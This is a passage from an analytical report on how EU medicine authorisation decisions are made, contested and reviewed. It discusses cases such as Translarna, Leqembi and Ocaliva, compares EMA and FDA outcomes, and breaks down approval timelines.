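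The Commission did not adopt the opinion and asked the committee to look again. According to *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna (ataluren)*, a statement from the patient charity Duchenne UK, EMA revisited the data and considered new studies but held to its view in June 2024 and again in October. The October opinion followed another re-examination, after which EMA's *Translarna* announcement stated that the medicine's effectiveness "has not been confirmed". On 28 March 2025 the Commission decided not to renew the authorisation, in line with the opinion.

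The committee therefore reached the same conclusion four times, and the Commission eventually followed it. But the authorisation remained in force for the 18 months between the first negative opinion and the decision. Returning an opinion to the committee delays patients' access to a new medicine that the committee favours, but prolongs the sale of an existing one that it wants off the market.

The Commission also softened the consequences. PTC Therapeutics (2025) announced on the day of the decision that the Commission had pointed to two provisions of EU medicines law that individual countries could use to keep supplying Translarna. One lets national authorities allow existing patients to continue treatment for a transitional period, and the other covers the special needs of individual patients. The binding decision followed the scientists' advice exactly, but countries could still lawfully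 choose a different result for their own patients.

### A return and a deadlock: Leqembi

Leqembi (lecanemab) is an antibody treatment for early Alzheimer's disease. It slightly slows the decline of memory and thinking, and it can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. The CHMP itself was divided over the drug. The committee recommended refusal on 25 July 2024, as Practical Neurology's *The CHMP Issues a Negative Opinion for the Approval of Leqembi* (2024) reports. After a re-examination, it adopted a positive opinion on 14 November for a narrower group of patients, excluding people with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, who run a higher risk of severe side effects.

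The Commission returned the opinion to the committee with two questions (EMA, 2025). It asked whether safety information that had emerged since November required a change to the opinion, and whether the risk-limiting measures were worded clearly enough for doctors and authorities to apply correctly. In late February 2025 the committee answered that the opinion did not need updating. Alzheimer Europe (2025), a federation of patient associations that was campaigning for a decision, wrote to the health commissioner that the committee had adopted the November opinion by majority but the February answer by consensus.

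The member states deadlocked in the Standing Committee on 21 March 2025. The Appeal Committee deadlocked on 7 April in separate votes on two draft decisions about Leqembi, both based on the November opinion. Alzheimer's Disease International's *European Commission appeals board unable to reach verdict on lecanemab* (2025) quotes the Commission's summary that there was "no qualified majority in favour of the two draft decisions".

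That left the Commission free to adopt the drafts, and on 15 April 2025 it authorised Leqembi under strict conditions. It said the authorisation was based on EMA's positive assessment. The decision came five months after the positive opinion, while the normal limit for this stage is 67 days.

It is unclear how close the governments came to stopping the medicine, because a deadlock could mean that a handful of countries withheld support or that a majority did. The Commission's published summary does not show which governments voted which way or why. A government can thus oppose the scientific committee's conclusion without defending its reasons in public. In September 2022 the General Court annulled Commission decisions that had denied access to documents showing member states' individual positions in one of these committees, and the Commission appealed, according to the European Commission's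 *Annexes to COM(2023)664* (2023).

The Leqembi case shows that member states use the decision stage to reopen the question of whether a medicine's benefits outweigh its harms after the CHMP has voted on it. Formally, the case was neither an override nor a near miss, because a refusal would have required a qualified majority against the draft or a change of mind at the Commission.

### A suspension by a court: Ocaliva

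Ocaliva (obeticholic acid) treats primary biliary cholangitis, a disease in which the immune system gradually destroys the bile ducts in the liver. Like Translarna, it had a conditional authorisation. The Commission asked the CHMP to review it, and the CHMP recommended revoking the authorisation. Euronews' *EU court halts Commission's ban on drug for rare liver disease* (2024) reports that the review found no significant benefit over a placebo in preventing death or disease progression in early-stage patients.

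The Commission revoked Ocaliva's authorisation on 30 August 2024. The supplier, Advanz Pharma, went to the General Court on 3 September, and the Court's president suspended the revocation the next day. The authorisation was valid again while the judges considered whether to grant longer interim protection. Pink Sheet's *Ocaliva*, a trade-press report, says that Advanz would have had to show a risk of serious and irreparable harm. Judges deciding such requests also consider whether the company has an arguable case and weigh its interests against those of public health. The Court's reasons were not public at the time.

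Later that year the Court declined to extend the suspension, according to pharmaphorum's *Court sides with EU on decision to revoke Ocaliva's license*, and the revocation took effect. A single judge had delayed a decision that every layer below the Court (the CHMP, the member-state committees and the Commission) still supported, before any court had examined whether it was lawful.

### How many overrides have there been?

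No official count of overrides seems to exist. The Commission's annual reports on committees give the numbers of votes, referrals and adopted acts, but do not record whether a draft followed the scientific opinion. A low number of contested votes does not show that overrides are rare, because member states could approve a draft that departed from EMA's advice without objecting.

The closest thing to a count comes from Alzheimer Europe (2025), which stated during the Leqembi dispute that cases had gone to the Appeal Committee fewer than 10 times in over 3,500 procedures since 2013, or less than 0.3%. The federation gave no list of these cases, and it had a reason to stress their rarity because it was arguing that the delay to Leqembi was exceptional. Its figure includes cases that reached the committee without the opinion being overruled, such as Leqembi, where the Commission followed the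 opinion. It excludes the Orphacol votes of 2011, which took place before the period it covers.

At least one override is known, Orphacol, and it did not last. The true number could be higher, especially if it includes departures on the wording or conditions of an authorisation that no company thought worth a lawsuit. It seems unlikely that many refusals against positive opinions remain undiscovered, because a company that has spent years on a medicine and has EMA's support has strong reason to go to court, as CTRS did, and to tell the press. Overrides in a company's favour are harder to rule out, since the company would have no cause to complain. But the Commission would have had to send EU governments a written explanation for each one, so a researcher with access to the decisions and their annexes could produce a proper count.

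There is also no count of the opinions that the Commission sends back to the committee. In three of the four cases here (Orphacol, Translarna and Leqembi), the committee reconsidered its opinion at the Commission's request and did not reverse its recommendation. Three cases chosen because they became controversial cannot show how such reconsiderations usually end.

### How courts review a departure from scientific advice

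In two cases in 2002, EU judges set limits on the Commission's freedom to depart from an opinion. One of them, *Pfizer Animal Health* (case T-13/99), concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic used as a growth promoter in animal feed. The Council of the EU, which represents the member-state governments, had banned this use for fear that it would breed resistant bacteria dangerous to humans. The scientific committee that advised on animal feed had concluded that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health, and Pfizer, its manufacturer, argued that the ban had no scientific basis.

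The General Court ruled against Pfizer. It held that political institutions may depart from a scientific committee's opinion, because scientists have expertise but no democratic responsibility for the public. The institutions must, however, give specific reasons, and those reasons must meet a scientific standard at least as high as the opinion's. They can base these reasons on a further opinion from the same committee or on other evidence of comparable weight. They may also act before scientists have proved a danger, provided the risk is more than hypothetical.

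The second case, *Artegodan* (case T-74/00), concerned appetite suppressants for obesity. The Commission had ordered their withdrawal after the CHMP's predecessor concluded that their benefits no longer outweighed their risks. The General Court annulled the withdrawals, mainly because the Commission lacked the power to order them for nationally authorised medicines. It added that the conditions for withdrawal were not met, since there were no new data on the medicines and only the medical profession's standard for judging efficacy had changed. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003 solely because the Commission lacked the power to order the withdrawals.

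In *Artegodan*, the General Court also observed that the Commission cannot carry out its own scientific assessment of a medicine, so it has to consult the committee. Judges cannot replace the committee's assessment with their own either. They check whether the committee worked properly, whether its reasoning is consistent, and whether there is an intelligible link between the evidence and the conclusion.

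Together, these rulings make it hard for the Commission to override an opinion on scientific grounds. It would have to answer an assessment by two national teams and a committee of 32 voters with reasons of the same scientific standard, although the Court has said that the Commission cannot assess a medicine. Realistically, it can either find another expert body of similar standing or ask the same committee again, as it did over Leqembi when new safety information appeared. When the Commission follows an opinion, it can rely on the committee's reasoning, and a challenger has to find a flaw in that reasoning or in the procedure, such as an expert with a conflict of interest.

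Legal objections are different, because judges decide for themselves what the law means. In the Orphacol case they found that the Commission had misunderstood "well-established use", and they did not need to choose between rival readings of clinical data to do so. The Commission has also lost on a legal point after agreeing with the scientists. In June 2015 the General Court annulled the Commission's authorisation of Kolbam, another cholic acid medicine, because Kolbam's product information undermined Orphacol's exclusive market rights, according to National Law Review's *General Court confirms market exclusivity rights*.

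Courts can also act against a Commission that avoids deciding. CTRS's 2012 lawsuit formally failed, but the Commission issued a decision before the judges could rule. *Orphacol* (García Molyneux, 2013), a case note on the Orphacol judgment, points to a ruling from the same year on genetically modified maize. In that ruling, the General Court warned the Commission against repeatedly requesting opinions from the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises on food risks, to put off a decision. The ruling applied an older committee procedure in a different field, but it suggests that a series of returns like the one over Translarna could become unlawful if the Commission had no real scientific question to ask.

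### Deference or rubber stamp?

The single known override cannot by itself show whether the Commission defers to sound opinions or signs whatever EMA sends, because most drafts that reach the Commission are uncontroversial. Companies have already resolved major objections during the assessment or withdrawn before a negative opinion. The four cases are more informative, although they are not typical.

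Some evidence suggests that the Commission does not simply rubber-stamp the CHMP's opinions. It asked the CHMP about new safety data on Leqembi and whether doctors would understand the restrictions, and it fought over Orphacol for two years against its own advisers and most of the member states. In both cases somebody at the Commission had read the file and formed a view. A non-scientific body can usefully make requests like those over Leqembi, since they concerned events after the opinion and the practical wording of its conditions.

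The outcomes give more support to the rubber-stamp reading. In all these cases, the Commission ended up with the CHMP's answer on the central scientific question of whether the benefits outweigh the risks, although in the Orphacol case it took a court ruling. Leqembi is the strongest example. The committee went from refusal to approval in less than four months, on the same trials and by a majority vote. The Commission then authorised the medicine although the governments had twice failed to support it. If the company had accepted the July opinion, the Commission would very probably have refused the medicine, so the votes of a few CHMP members decided the outcome.

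The Commission behaves much the same way when authorising new genetically modified foods and feeds, to which governments object far more often. EFSA supplies the scientific opinion for these authorisations. The Commission's working document shows that in 2024 the responsible committee deadlocked on all ten drafts that it voted on or that came back from the previous year. The Appeal Committee also deadlocked on all ten, and the Commission adopted every one. The European Parliament later passed resolutions objecting to several of these decisions, but the resolutions did not undo them. In both fields, the Commission seems to adopt the draft that rests on its agency's advice unless a qualified majority stops it.

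There are good reasons for such a rule. If the Commission had refused Leqembi after the deadlock, it would have needed a new draft, a scientific justification strong enough to survive in court, and another round of votes. Doing nothing would have given the company the same grounds to sue that CTRS had. The Commission already had written reasons only for adopting the draft. The rule also protects the scientists, since a government that dislikes an opinion gains little by pressing the Commission to ignore it. The Translarna case is consistent with this: patients and the company wanted the medicine to stay, and the Commission gave them another assessment and a reference to national exceptions but did not change the result.

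The Commission offers little protection against a scientific mistake by the CHMP. It adopted the negative opinions on Aplidin and Hopveus, and only the courts took up the companies' complaints about the experts. If the CHMP misjudged a medicine's benefits without breaking a procedural rule, the Commission would probably adopt the error and the judges would probably let it stand. The member states have scientific staff who could notice the error, in the same national agencies that supply the CHMP's assessors, but they can only vote to block a draft decision, not correct the opinion.

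Deferring this often is therefore reasonable only if the opinions are good, and the Commission's agreement is not evidence of that. Comparing the opinions with other regulators' decisions is a better test, because those regulators' scientists often judge the same trials. By the time the EU authorised Leqembi, regulators in the United States, Japan and the United Kingdom had already approved it.

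## How consistent are the outcomes between regulators and between countries?

Companies often submit the same new medicine to both EMA and the American FDA, with much the same trial evidence, so comparing the two agencies' decisions shows how far the outcome depends on the regulator. Consistency can also be checked within the EU, because the CHMP sometimes assesses the same medicine twice, and 27 countries are supposed to act on the same decision once the Commission has authorised a medicine.

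### Agreement with the FDA

Officials from the EMA and the FDA made the best-known comparison of the two agencies' decisions. *A Comparison of EMA and FDA Decisions for New Drug Marketing Applications* (Kashoki, Hanaizi and colleagues, 2019) examined 107 applications from 2014 to 2016 on which both agencies had reached an outcome. It compared whether each agency approved the medicine, the type of approval and the patients it covered, and looked for the reasons behind any differences. The agencies agreed on whether to approve the medicine in 98 cases at first, and in 105 after companies resubmitted applications or asked for a re-examination.

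*EMA and FDA Historically Agree on Just About Every New Drug Approval* (Brennan, 2019) reports that in eight of the nine early disagreements, EMA supported a medicine that the FDA initially declined. In the ninth, the FDA approved Ninlaro, a multiple myeloma drug, and EMA later agreed. The two lasting disagreements concerned corifollitropin alfa, a fertility drug, and ataluren (Translarna), a muscular dystrophy drug. Both received EU authorisation but no FDA approval.

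Differences in procedure explain much of the early gap between the FDA and EMA. When evidence is missing, the FDA turns the application down and the company applies again, whereas EMA's committee, the CHMP, pauses its review and asks for the evidence within the same procedure. Most of the FDA's second-round approvals used data that EMA had already received in its only round.

The remaining differences, including those over the type of approval and the range of patients, arose mainly because the agencies drew different conclusions about efficacy. Brennan gives an example from 2019, after the study period. The FDA had approved Endari (glutamine) for sickle cell disease because trial patients taking it had fewer hospital visits, on average, than those on placebo. The CHMP considered that the main study had not shown this.

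The next most common reason was that the agencies had received different data. Companies usually applied to the FDA first, so EMA often saw additional trials or longer follow-up, especially for cancer medicines. EMA reports that in those cases it was more likely than the FDA to grant a standard approval or approve a broader use. A legal summary that Paquet co-wrote lists less common reasons, such as doubts about data integrity and manufacturing. According to the summary, the study covered a short period, left out important categories of biological medicines and included many cancer drugs.

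Companies tend to withdraw weak applications, so agencies approve most of those they decide on, which also makes high agreement likely. Two agencies that each approved 95% of applications at random would agree on about 90% of them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the agencies usually approve the same medicines than that they would reject the same ones.

The agencies appear to differ much more in newer studies that count approvals. Lau and Seifert (2025), in *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, found that 347 new drugs were approved by both agencies between 2013 and 2023, while 42 were approved only in the EU and 185 only in the United States. But a drug missing from one list was not necessarily refused there, because its maker may never have applied.

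Ding, Hopkins and Martin (2026), in *Discordance in orphan drug approvals between the U.S. Food and Drug Administration*, traced 814 FDA approvals for rare diseases from 2011 to 2023 and found that 271, a third, had no matching EU authorisation by the end of 2023. EMA had refused only nine of them. Companies had withdrawn another 11 applications, 19 authorisations had ended or were suspended, and 30 more drugs gained authorisation in 2024 and 2025. The researchers concluded by elimination that companies had never applied to EMA for most of the other 202, perhaps for commercial reasons. The gap in approvals affects patients, but it is weak evidence of whether the two agencies' scientists disagree.

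Regulators agree less on the details of an approval than on whether to approve. *Discrepancies in the therapeutic indications granted* covers 36 new cancer drugs from 2020 to 2022. For 15 of them, EMA and the FDA differed notably on the approved use, for example on whether a patient must have tried another treatment first. *FDA first to global follow-on* looks at cancer drugs that the FDA approved by an expedited route and other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 approvals by EMA, the agency relied on the same pivotal trial as the FDA but differed from the FDA in at least one part of the analysis.

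The FDA and EMA differ most when they have the least evidence. Each has a scheme that gives extra support to promising medicines in development, called Breakthrough Therapy at the FDA and PRIME at EMA. *Considering Global Development?* (Hanaizi, Kweder and colleagues, 2022) compared the outcomes for 151 requests that companies had made to both schemes by the end of 2020. The agencies agreed on 93, or 62%. Since they granted and refused requests in fairly similar numbers, they would have agreed on roughly half by chance.

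These researchers, who also work at the two agencies, could use internal files to see why the agencies had reached different decisions on the other 58 requests. The agencies had received different data for seven requests and applied different policies to 13, and four concerned diseases for which the available treatments differed between regions. In the remaining 34 cases, the agencies had the same data and interpreted them differently. EMA refused 23 of these requests and the FDA refused 11. The FDA supported all seven cancer medicines among the 34, while EMA supported none of them. The agencies disagreed about how much data was enough, how strong the early findings were, and whether the trial had measured something that matters to patients.

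At the other extreme are generic medicines, where the main question is whether a copy matches an existing product. Kadam and a colleague, writing for the FDA's generic drugs office, reported 95% agreement with EMA between 2017 and 2020. Richard Pazdur, who headed the FDA's cancer centre, described the general pattern, as quoted in Citeline's *New Oncologics Overwhelmingly Approved In US Before EU*. He said that drug reviews have an "inherent degree of subjectivity" and that the more problems an application has, the more regulators are likely to differ.

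### What agreement shows about correctness

When two agencies agree, their decision probably does not depend on the habits of one team of assessors. But both could still be wrong, because their judgements are not independent. They mostly assess the same trials, which the company designed and paid for. They also follow the same international guidelines and share information in joint working groups on subjects such as cancer and rare diseases. If a trial exaggerates a drug's effect, both agencies are likely to overestimate it.

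The FDA gave olaratumab (Lartruvo), a drug for a cancer called soft tissue sarcoma, an accelerated approval, and the EU gave it a conditional authorisation, both on early evidence that patients lived longer. *Regulatory Pathways Supporting Expedited Drug Development and Approval in ICH Member Countries* reports that a larger trial, ANNOUNCE, then found no survival benefit from adding olaratumab to standard chemotherapy. A table of agreement rates would have counted olaratumab as a success for both agencies.

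Disagreement between regulators does not prove that one of them made an error. They can reasonably reach different decisions if they compare a drug with different existing treatments or differ in how much uncertainty they tolerate. Only later evidence can show who was right, and it has settled one of the two lasting disagreements in the Kashoki study, over Translarna, in the FDA's favour. The Commission declined to renew the drug's authorisation in 2025, after the CHMP had repeatedly found that its effectiveness was unconfirmed.

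### Reversals on re-examination

No official reversal rate seems to exist, but one study provides some of the figures needed to calculate it. Pennings, Boruah and Zwiers (2026), in *Clinical evidence deficiencies drive CHMP negative opinions and pre-opinion withdrawals*, studied applications for new medicines that failed between 2021 and 2025. All three work for a consultancy that advises companies on such applications. They found 16 medicines that had received a negative opinion. Four companies accepted the opinion and 12 asked for a re-examination. Seven of the re-examinations ended in a second negative opinion and five in withdrawal.

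Those figures contain no reversals, because they cover only medicines that remained without an authorisation. The CHMP also reversed its first negative opinions on the lung cancer drug Krazati in 2023 and the Alzheimer's antibodies Leqembi in 2024 and Kisunla in 2025. Adding these medicines gives 19 first negative opinions, of which the committee reversed at least three, or about one in six. Of the ten re-examinations that ran to a final opinion, at least three ended in the company's favour. These are minimum estimates based on small numbers.

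At this reversal rate, a first refusal is fairly stable, though far from final for a company that persists. Not every reversal means the committee contradicted itself. Kisunla, like Leqembi, won support only for a narrower group of patients, excluding those with two copies of the ApoE4 gene variant, so the committee was partly answering a different question.

Most refusals stand because the most common objections concern the clinical evidence, and a company cannot submit new evidence during a re-examination. Pennings and colleagues found clinical objections in all 16 refusals, with poor study design and insufficient evidence of efficacy in 13 each. Typical faults were trials without a control group where one was feasible, and follow-up too short for the disease.

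Many negative judgements never become opinions because companies withdraw their applications first. Alongside the 16 refusals, the researchers found 31 applications that companies had withdrawn with unfavourable assessments. *Critical analysis of withdrawn drug applications in marketing authorization procedures* covers 330 withdrawn applications from 2006 to 2024, including some to extend existing authorisations. The CHMP did not support 87% of them at the time of withdrawal. Nobody can know whether the committee would have kept those views if the companies had challenged them.

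### Medicines authorised on early data

The committee's judgement on a conditional authorisation can be checked later, because the company still has to complete its data. Before recommending one, the committee must judge that the benefit of having the medicine now outweighs the risk from the missing evidence. The authorisation lasts one year and can be renewed. It can become a standard authorisation once the company has delivered its studies, or end if the results are disappointing.

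Outright reversals were rare for a long time. EMA's review of the first ten years, to mid-2016, counted 30 conditional authorisations, none of which the Commission had revoked. Eleven had become standard, 17 were still conditional and companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons.

More recent figures suggest that early uncertainty often lasts for years. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* reports that most of the cancer medicines given conditional approval rested on small trials that had no control group and measured substitutes for what patients care about, such as tumour shrinkage instead of survival. By March 2025, fewer than half of the medicines had gained a standard authorisation or left the market. The conditional authorisations then ranged from just over two years old to more than seven. The United States has a similar backlog. Of about 165 cancer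 drugs that received accelerated approval between 1992 and 2021, 69 had gained full approval, according to the account that describes the ANNOUNCE trial.

A mistaken authorisation can go unnoticed while questions about the medicine remain unanswered. *The challenges of access to innovative medicines with limited evidence* cites a study of cancer medicines that EMA recommended between 2009 and 2013, by any authorisation route. Of 44 uses that had no evidence of longer survival at first, only three had it after several years on the market. Longer survival is not the only benefit, and many companies may not have measured it. But patients and health systems were paying for medicines whose value remained unknown.

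The same article argues that conditional authorisations should be reversible but in practice barely are. Its leading example, ataluren, has since lost its authorisation, as has Ocaliva, and olaratumab had already lost its authorisation in 2019. The argument still has force because ataluren stayed on the EU market for more than ten years. The CHMP voted against ataluren in January 2014, then supported it on re-examination four months later. In all, the CHMP reversed its opinion on ataluren twice, and EMA and the FDA also disagreed about it.

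Commercial withdrawals make the record hard to interpret. *Trends in orphan medicinal products approvals in the European Union between 2010–2022* found that, of 192 medicines for rare diseases, six had lost their authorisation by the end of 2023. Four of the six authorisations had been conditional. Companies gave commercial reasons for five of the withdrawals, and only olaratumab's followed an EU review. A company whose follow-up study looks unpromising has a reason to withdraw its medicine before the committee rules on the study, although some of these medicines may just have sold poorly.

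### Suspending a vaccine that EMA supported

After the Commission has authorised a medicine, national governments can still treat it differently, as they did with AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The Commission granted the vaccine a conditional authorisation on 29 January 2021. On 11 March Denmark paused its use after reports of blood clots in vaccinated people, and Germany, France, Italy and Spain did the same on 15 March. While EMA investigated, it maintained that the benefits outweighed the risks. Its safety committee, PRAC, confirmed that view on 18 March. PRAC found no increase in the overall risk of clots, but it could not rule out a link with a very rare kind that occurs with low blood platelets. Most of the countries that had paused the vaccine resumed using it within days.

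The law allowed the pauses. Article 20 of the 2004 Regulation lets a member state suspend the use of an EU-authorised medicine on its territory when urgent action is essential to protect health. The state must give the Commission and EMA its reasons by the next working day, and may maintain the suspension until the EU reaches a definitive decision. Governments also run their own vaccination campaigns, and an EU authorisation does not oblige them to use a product.

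Even so, the common finding did not hold across member states. National authorities had access to the same reports as EMA and faced the same question of whether to keep vaccinating while experts looked into the clots. Germany acted on the advice of the Paul Ehrlich Institute, its vaccines agency, which also supplies experts to EMA. Four of the largest member states stopped using the vaccine on the same day, which suggests that governments were watching each other as well as the data.

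The national authorities were not irrational, however. In April EMA added the clots to the product information as a very rare side effect, so the signal that had worried the Germans was real. EMA and the governments disagreed about how to respond to a few alarming cases before anyone could explain them, and weighing benefits against risks for the whole population does not settle that question.

National policies then diverged for longer. France restricted the vaccine to people aged 55 and over, Germany chose 60, and Denmark dropped it from its campaign. EMA published an analysis of the benefits and risks by age and infection rate for national authorities to use in their decisions, but set no age limit itself. These later differences are easier to defend, because a country with few infections and plenty of other vaccines gained less from this one than a country with many infections and few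 alternatives. The same evidence could therefore justify different policies.

### Emergency use and moral exceptions

In January 2021 Hungary's medicines authority departed from the common system by allowing the use of two vaccines that had no EU authorisation, Russia's Sputnik V and one from the Chinese company Sinopharm. Article 5(2) of Directive 2001/83, the EU's general law on medicines, permits this by letting a member state temporarily authorise the distribution of an unauthorised medicine in response to the spread of a disease, a toxin, a chemical agent or nuclear radiation. The United Kingdom had used the same power for the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020, while EU medicines law still applied there.

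Hungary acted without an EMA opinion on either vaccine, so its decision did not contradict an EU finding. EMA began a review of Sputnik V in March 2021, but neither vaccine ever received an EU authorisation. This affected travellers when the EU introduced its COVID-19 travel certificate later that year. Member states that relaxed travel restrictions for vaccinated people had to accept the EU-authorised vaccines and could choose whether to accept others. A Hungarian who had received the Sinopharm vaccine might therefore count as vaccinated in one country and not in another.

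A third kind of departure requires no scientific justification. Article 4(4) of the same directive leaves intact any national law that prohibits or restricts the sale, supply or use of medicines as contraceptives or abortifacients (drugs that cause an abortion). States only have to notify the Commission of these laws. Under the 2004 Regulation, this exception also applies to centrally authorised medicines.

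The morning-after pill ellaOne shows the effect. In January 2015, on the CHMP's advice, the Commission decided that pharmacies could sell it without a prescription. But Hungary kept the prescription requirement, and Poland, which had dropped it, brought it back in 2017. Neither country had to show that the committee was wrong about the pill's safety. By writing the exception into the law, the member states kept a moral dispute out of the scientific assessment, but they also allowed the rules for selling the same medicine to differ between countries.

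### Authorised but not available

Unequal availability affects far more medicines than any of these exceptions do, because companies choose where to launch a medicine and each country decides whether to pay for it. EFPIA, the trade association for the research-based drug industry, commissions an annual survey of availability from the data company IQVIA. The *EFPIA Patients W.A.I.T. Indicator 2025 Survey* (Newton, Stoddart and colleagues, 2026) counted how many of the 168 innovative medicines authorised centrally between 2021 and 2024 were available in each country on 5 January 2026. "Available" generally meant that the medicine was on the public reimbursement list.

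In the average EU country, 76 of the 168 medicines (45%) were available. 28% were fully available, and 17% were available with restrictions, such as use only in some patients or by individual request. Germany had the highest availability, at 93%. Malta had the lowest in the EU, at 13%, and three countries outside the EU were at 5%.

For medicines that do arrive, the mean wait between EU authorisation and availability is 597 days in the survey, up from 578 in the previous edition and 504 in the 2019 survey. EFPIA's *Patients in Europe waiting longer for new medicines as inequality grows* (2026) gives a median of 532 days, with 56 in Germany and 1,201 in Romania. A Romanian patient may therefore wait more than three years after the same EU authorisation for a medicine that a German patient can get within two months.

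National industry associations supply the survey's data, and EFPIA uses them to argue for higher spending on medicines and faster access. The survey is more reliable for comparing countries than for measuring how many people go untreated, because a place on a reimbursement list does not show how many patients receive the drug, and some patients get medicines through other channels.

The law allows these differences, and they do not show that governments doubt the science. A health ministry can accept that a drug's benefits outweigh its harms and still decide that the benefit is too small for the price, or that the company has not shown the drug to be better than a cheaper treatment. Some national bodies re-examine the trials when they make that judgement and may find the evidence unconvincing. In effect, a country can then decline on scientific grounds to fund a medicine that its government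 voted to authorise, and it need not tell the Commission why.

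## How long does an authorisation take, and where does the time go?

A medicine has to get through the centralised procedure before it can start waiting for a place on national reimbursement lists. In 2025 the procedure took an average of 421 days from the start of the assessment to the Commission's decision, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, down from 434 days in 2024. The deadlines for the assessors and the Commission add up to only 277 days, 210 for the scientific assessment and 67 for the decision. The difference comes from clock stops, when the assessment pauses while the company prepares its answers.

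### The timetable in parts

A full application normally goes through six stages. The durations of the first five come from the step-by-step guide by the European Medicines Agency.

| Stage | Who is working | Usual or maximum time |
|---|---|---|
| First assessment, ending with the list of questions | Rapporteurs' teams, CHMP and PRAC | Up to 120 days |
| First clock stop | Company | Usually three months |
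| Assessment of the answers, ending with the list of outstanding issues | Rapporteurs' teams, CHMP and PRAC | Up to 60 days |
| Second clock stop | Company | Usually one month |
| Final assessment and opinion | Rapporteurs' teams, CHMP and PRAC | Up to 30 days |
| Binding decision | Commission and member states | Usually within 67 days |

The assessment takes about 11 months if its two pauses, called clock stops, are short, and the decision brings the total to about 13. The company proposes how long each clock stop should last and the CHMP has to agree, so they can be longer. The trade guide *What should you know about EU and US Drug Approval?* gives ranges of three to six months for the first clock stop and one to three for the second.

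Companies take longer than the usual four months. The average clock-stop time was 159 days in 2025, down 46 days from a peak of about 205 in 2022, according to EMA's *Key achievements in 2025*. That year, the average medicine spent more time in clock stops than under assessment, as Citeline's *EMA Tightens Clock-Stop Rules To Address Impact On Drug Approval Timelines* reports.

Subtracting the companies' average of 159 days from the average total of 421 leaves 262 for EMA and the Commission together, slightly less than the 277 the law allows them. The two averages may not cover exactly the same applications, so the split is approximate, but companies seem to account for more than a third of the total.

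Companies spend some of that time explaining or reanalysing data they already have, and some of it waiting for more data. Citeline's *EMA Says No To Extending Clock-Stops For Immature Marketing Applications* describes companies that apply with very early results from a trial and then ask for a longer clock stop so that they can add later ones. Applying early can save a company time, because the assessors can work on the rest of the dossier while the trial continues. But the national teams then have to keep staff available for a file that may not come back on time, and assess the same trial twice.

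EMA has responded by making extensions harder to obtain. It is also arranging earlier meetings between companies, its own staff and the rapporteurs, so that companies learn before they apply whether their evidence is mature enough. This moves some of the delay to before the clock starts, so the 421 days do not include it. They also exclude the seven months' notice that EMA asks companies to give before they apply.

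### How the EU compares with the FDA

The Centre for Innovation in Regulatory Science (CIRS), a research group that tracks medicines regulators, publishes the standard comparison of approval times. Its median times for new active substances approved in 2024 were 290 days in Japan, 356 in the US, 363 in Canada, 369 in Australia, 430 in the EU (including the Commission's decision) and 444 in Switzerland (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Japan's PMDA had shortest review times for new drugs*).

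The FDA is 74 days faster than the EU, not much more than the 67 days allowed for the Commission's stage, which has no American equivalent. CIRS also found that the widest gap, between Japan and Switzerland, shrinks when only the time to the end of the scientific assessment is counted. This suggests that scientists in different countries work at more similar speeds than the total times indicate.

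Layered decisions cannot be the main explanation for the ranking, however, because Japan and Switzerland each have a single national regulator, and Japan ranked first and Switzerland last. Switzerland's regulator, Swissmedic, found that in 2024 EMA was 14% faster than it was and the FDA 41% faster.

According to the trade guide, the FDA first spends up to 14 days on an administrative check and then about 60 days deciding whether the application is complete enough to review. If it is not complete enough, the FDA can refuse to file it, which ends the process before any scientific evaluation. The evaluation takes around eight months, somewhat longer than the CHMP's 210 days. Reviewers send questions throughout, and the company has to answer while the review continues, because the American procedure has no clock stops.

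The whole process takes about 12 months on average. Pink Sheet's *US FDA’s Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median of 11.7 months for novel drugs approved in 2024, which matches the CIRS figure. The FDA agrees review goals with the industry in return for user fees. RAPS's *CDER approved 46 novel drugs in 2025* (2026) quotes a senior FDA official saying the agency met its goals 96% of the time and approved 85% of that year's novel drugs in the first review cycle.

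The other 15% needed at least a second FDA review cycle, often for work that a company in the EU would have done during a clock stop. Missing evidence therefore adds a few months to the EU procedure for many medicines, while in the United States it delays a minority of medicines by a whole extra cycle. Comparing only first-cycle approvals would make the FDA look faster than it is for a company with an incomplete dossier.

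The two agencies also use fast procedures at different rates. Half of the novel drugs the FDA approved in 2025 had used one of its expedited programmes, such as priority review. According to CIRS, EMA approved no new active substance under its accelerated procedure in 2024. This difference, rather than the speed of ordinary reviews, accounts for part of the gap between 356 and 430 days.

EU patients also wait because companies apply later in the EU than elsewhere. In 2024 companies applied to EMA a median of 49 days after their first application anywhere, which was usually to the FDA. That delay is a commercial choice, so changing EMA's timetable would not directly remove it.

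### Accelerated assessment

EMA has three ways of getting a medicine to patients sooner. Accelerated assessment shortens the scientific review, conditional authorisation lets a company apply with less evidence, and rolling review lets the assessors start before the application is complete.

Accelerated assessment cuts the active time from 210 days to 150. It is open to medicines of major interest for public health, such as the first treatment for a disease. The company asks for it before applying for authorisation, and the CHMP decides. Medicines in the PRIME scheme are the natural candidates, but EMA admitted to it only 16 of the 56 medicines on which it adopted a recommendation in 2025.

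Accelerated procedures took an average of 209 days in 2025, including the Commission's decision, and 216 in 2024. That is about half the overall average of 421 days, but the shorter deadline accounts for only 60 days of the difference. Most of the rest must come from shorter clock stops and quicker decisions.

The 209-day average covers only medicines that stayed in the accelerated procedure, so it isn't a good estimate of how long a company entering the procedure can expect to wait. The CHMP can move a medicine back to the ordinary timetable if the assessors find serious problems or the company needs a long pause. The medicines that remain are those whose evidence raised few difficulties, and they would probably have been faster than most on the ordinary timetable too.

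Applications seem to lose accelerated status often. According to CIRS, no new active substance received accelerated approval in 2024 because companies had withdrawn the applications or EMA had converted them to standard reviews. This covers only one year, so it does not give a long-run rate of loss. Some products did finish on the accelerated timetable in 2024, since EMA reports an average time for those procedures, but they may have been vaccines or other products outside the CIRS definition.

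Under an accelerated timetable, the assessors promise to review an application faster, provided that the company has left them little to ask about. Otherwise, the procedure goes back to its normal length.

### Conditional authorisation and rolling review

A conditional authorisation saves time before the assessment, because the company can apply before it has finished all its studies. The CHMP still has 210 days to assess the application. For a slowly progressing disease, applying earlier may save years, far more than any change to the CHMP's timetable could. In a public health emergency, a company may also submit less complete laboratory and manufacturing data than usual.

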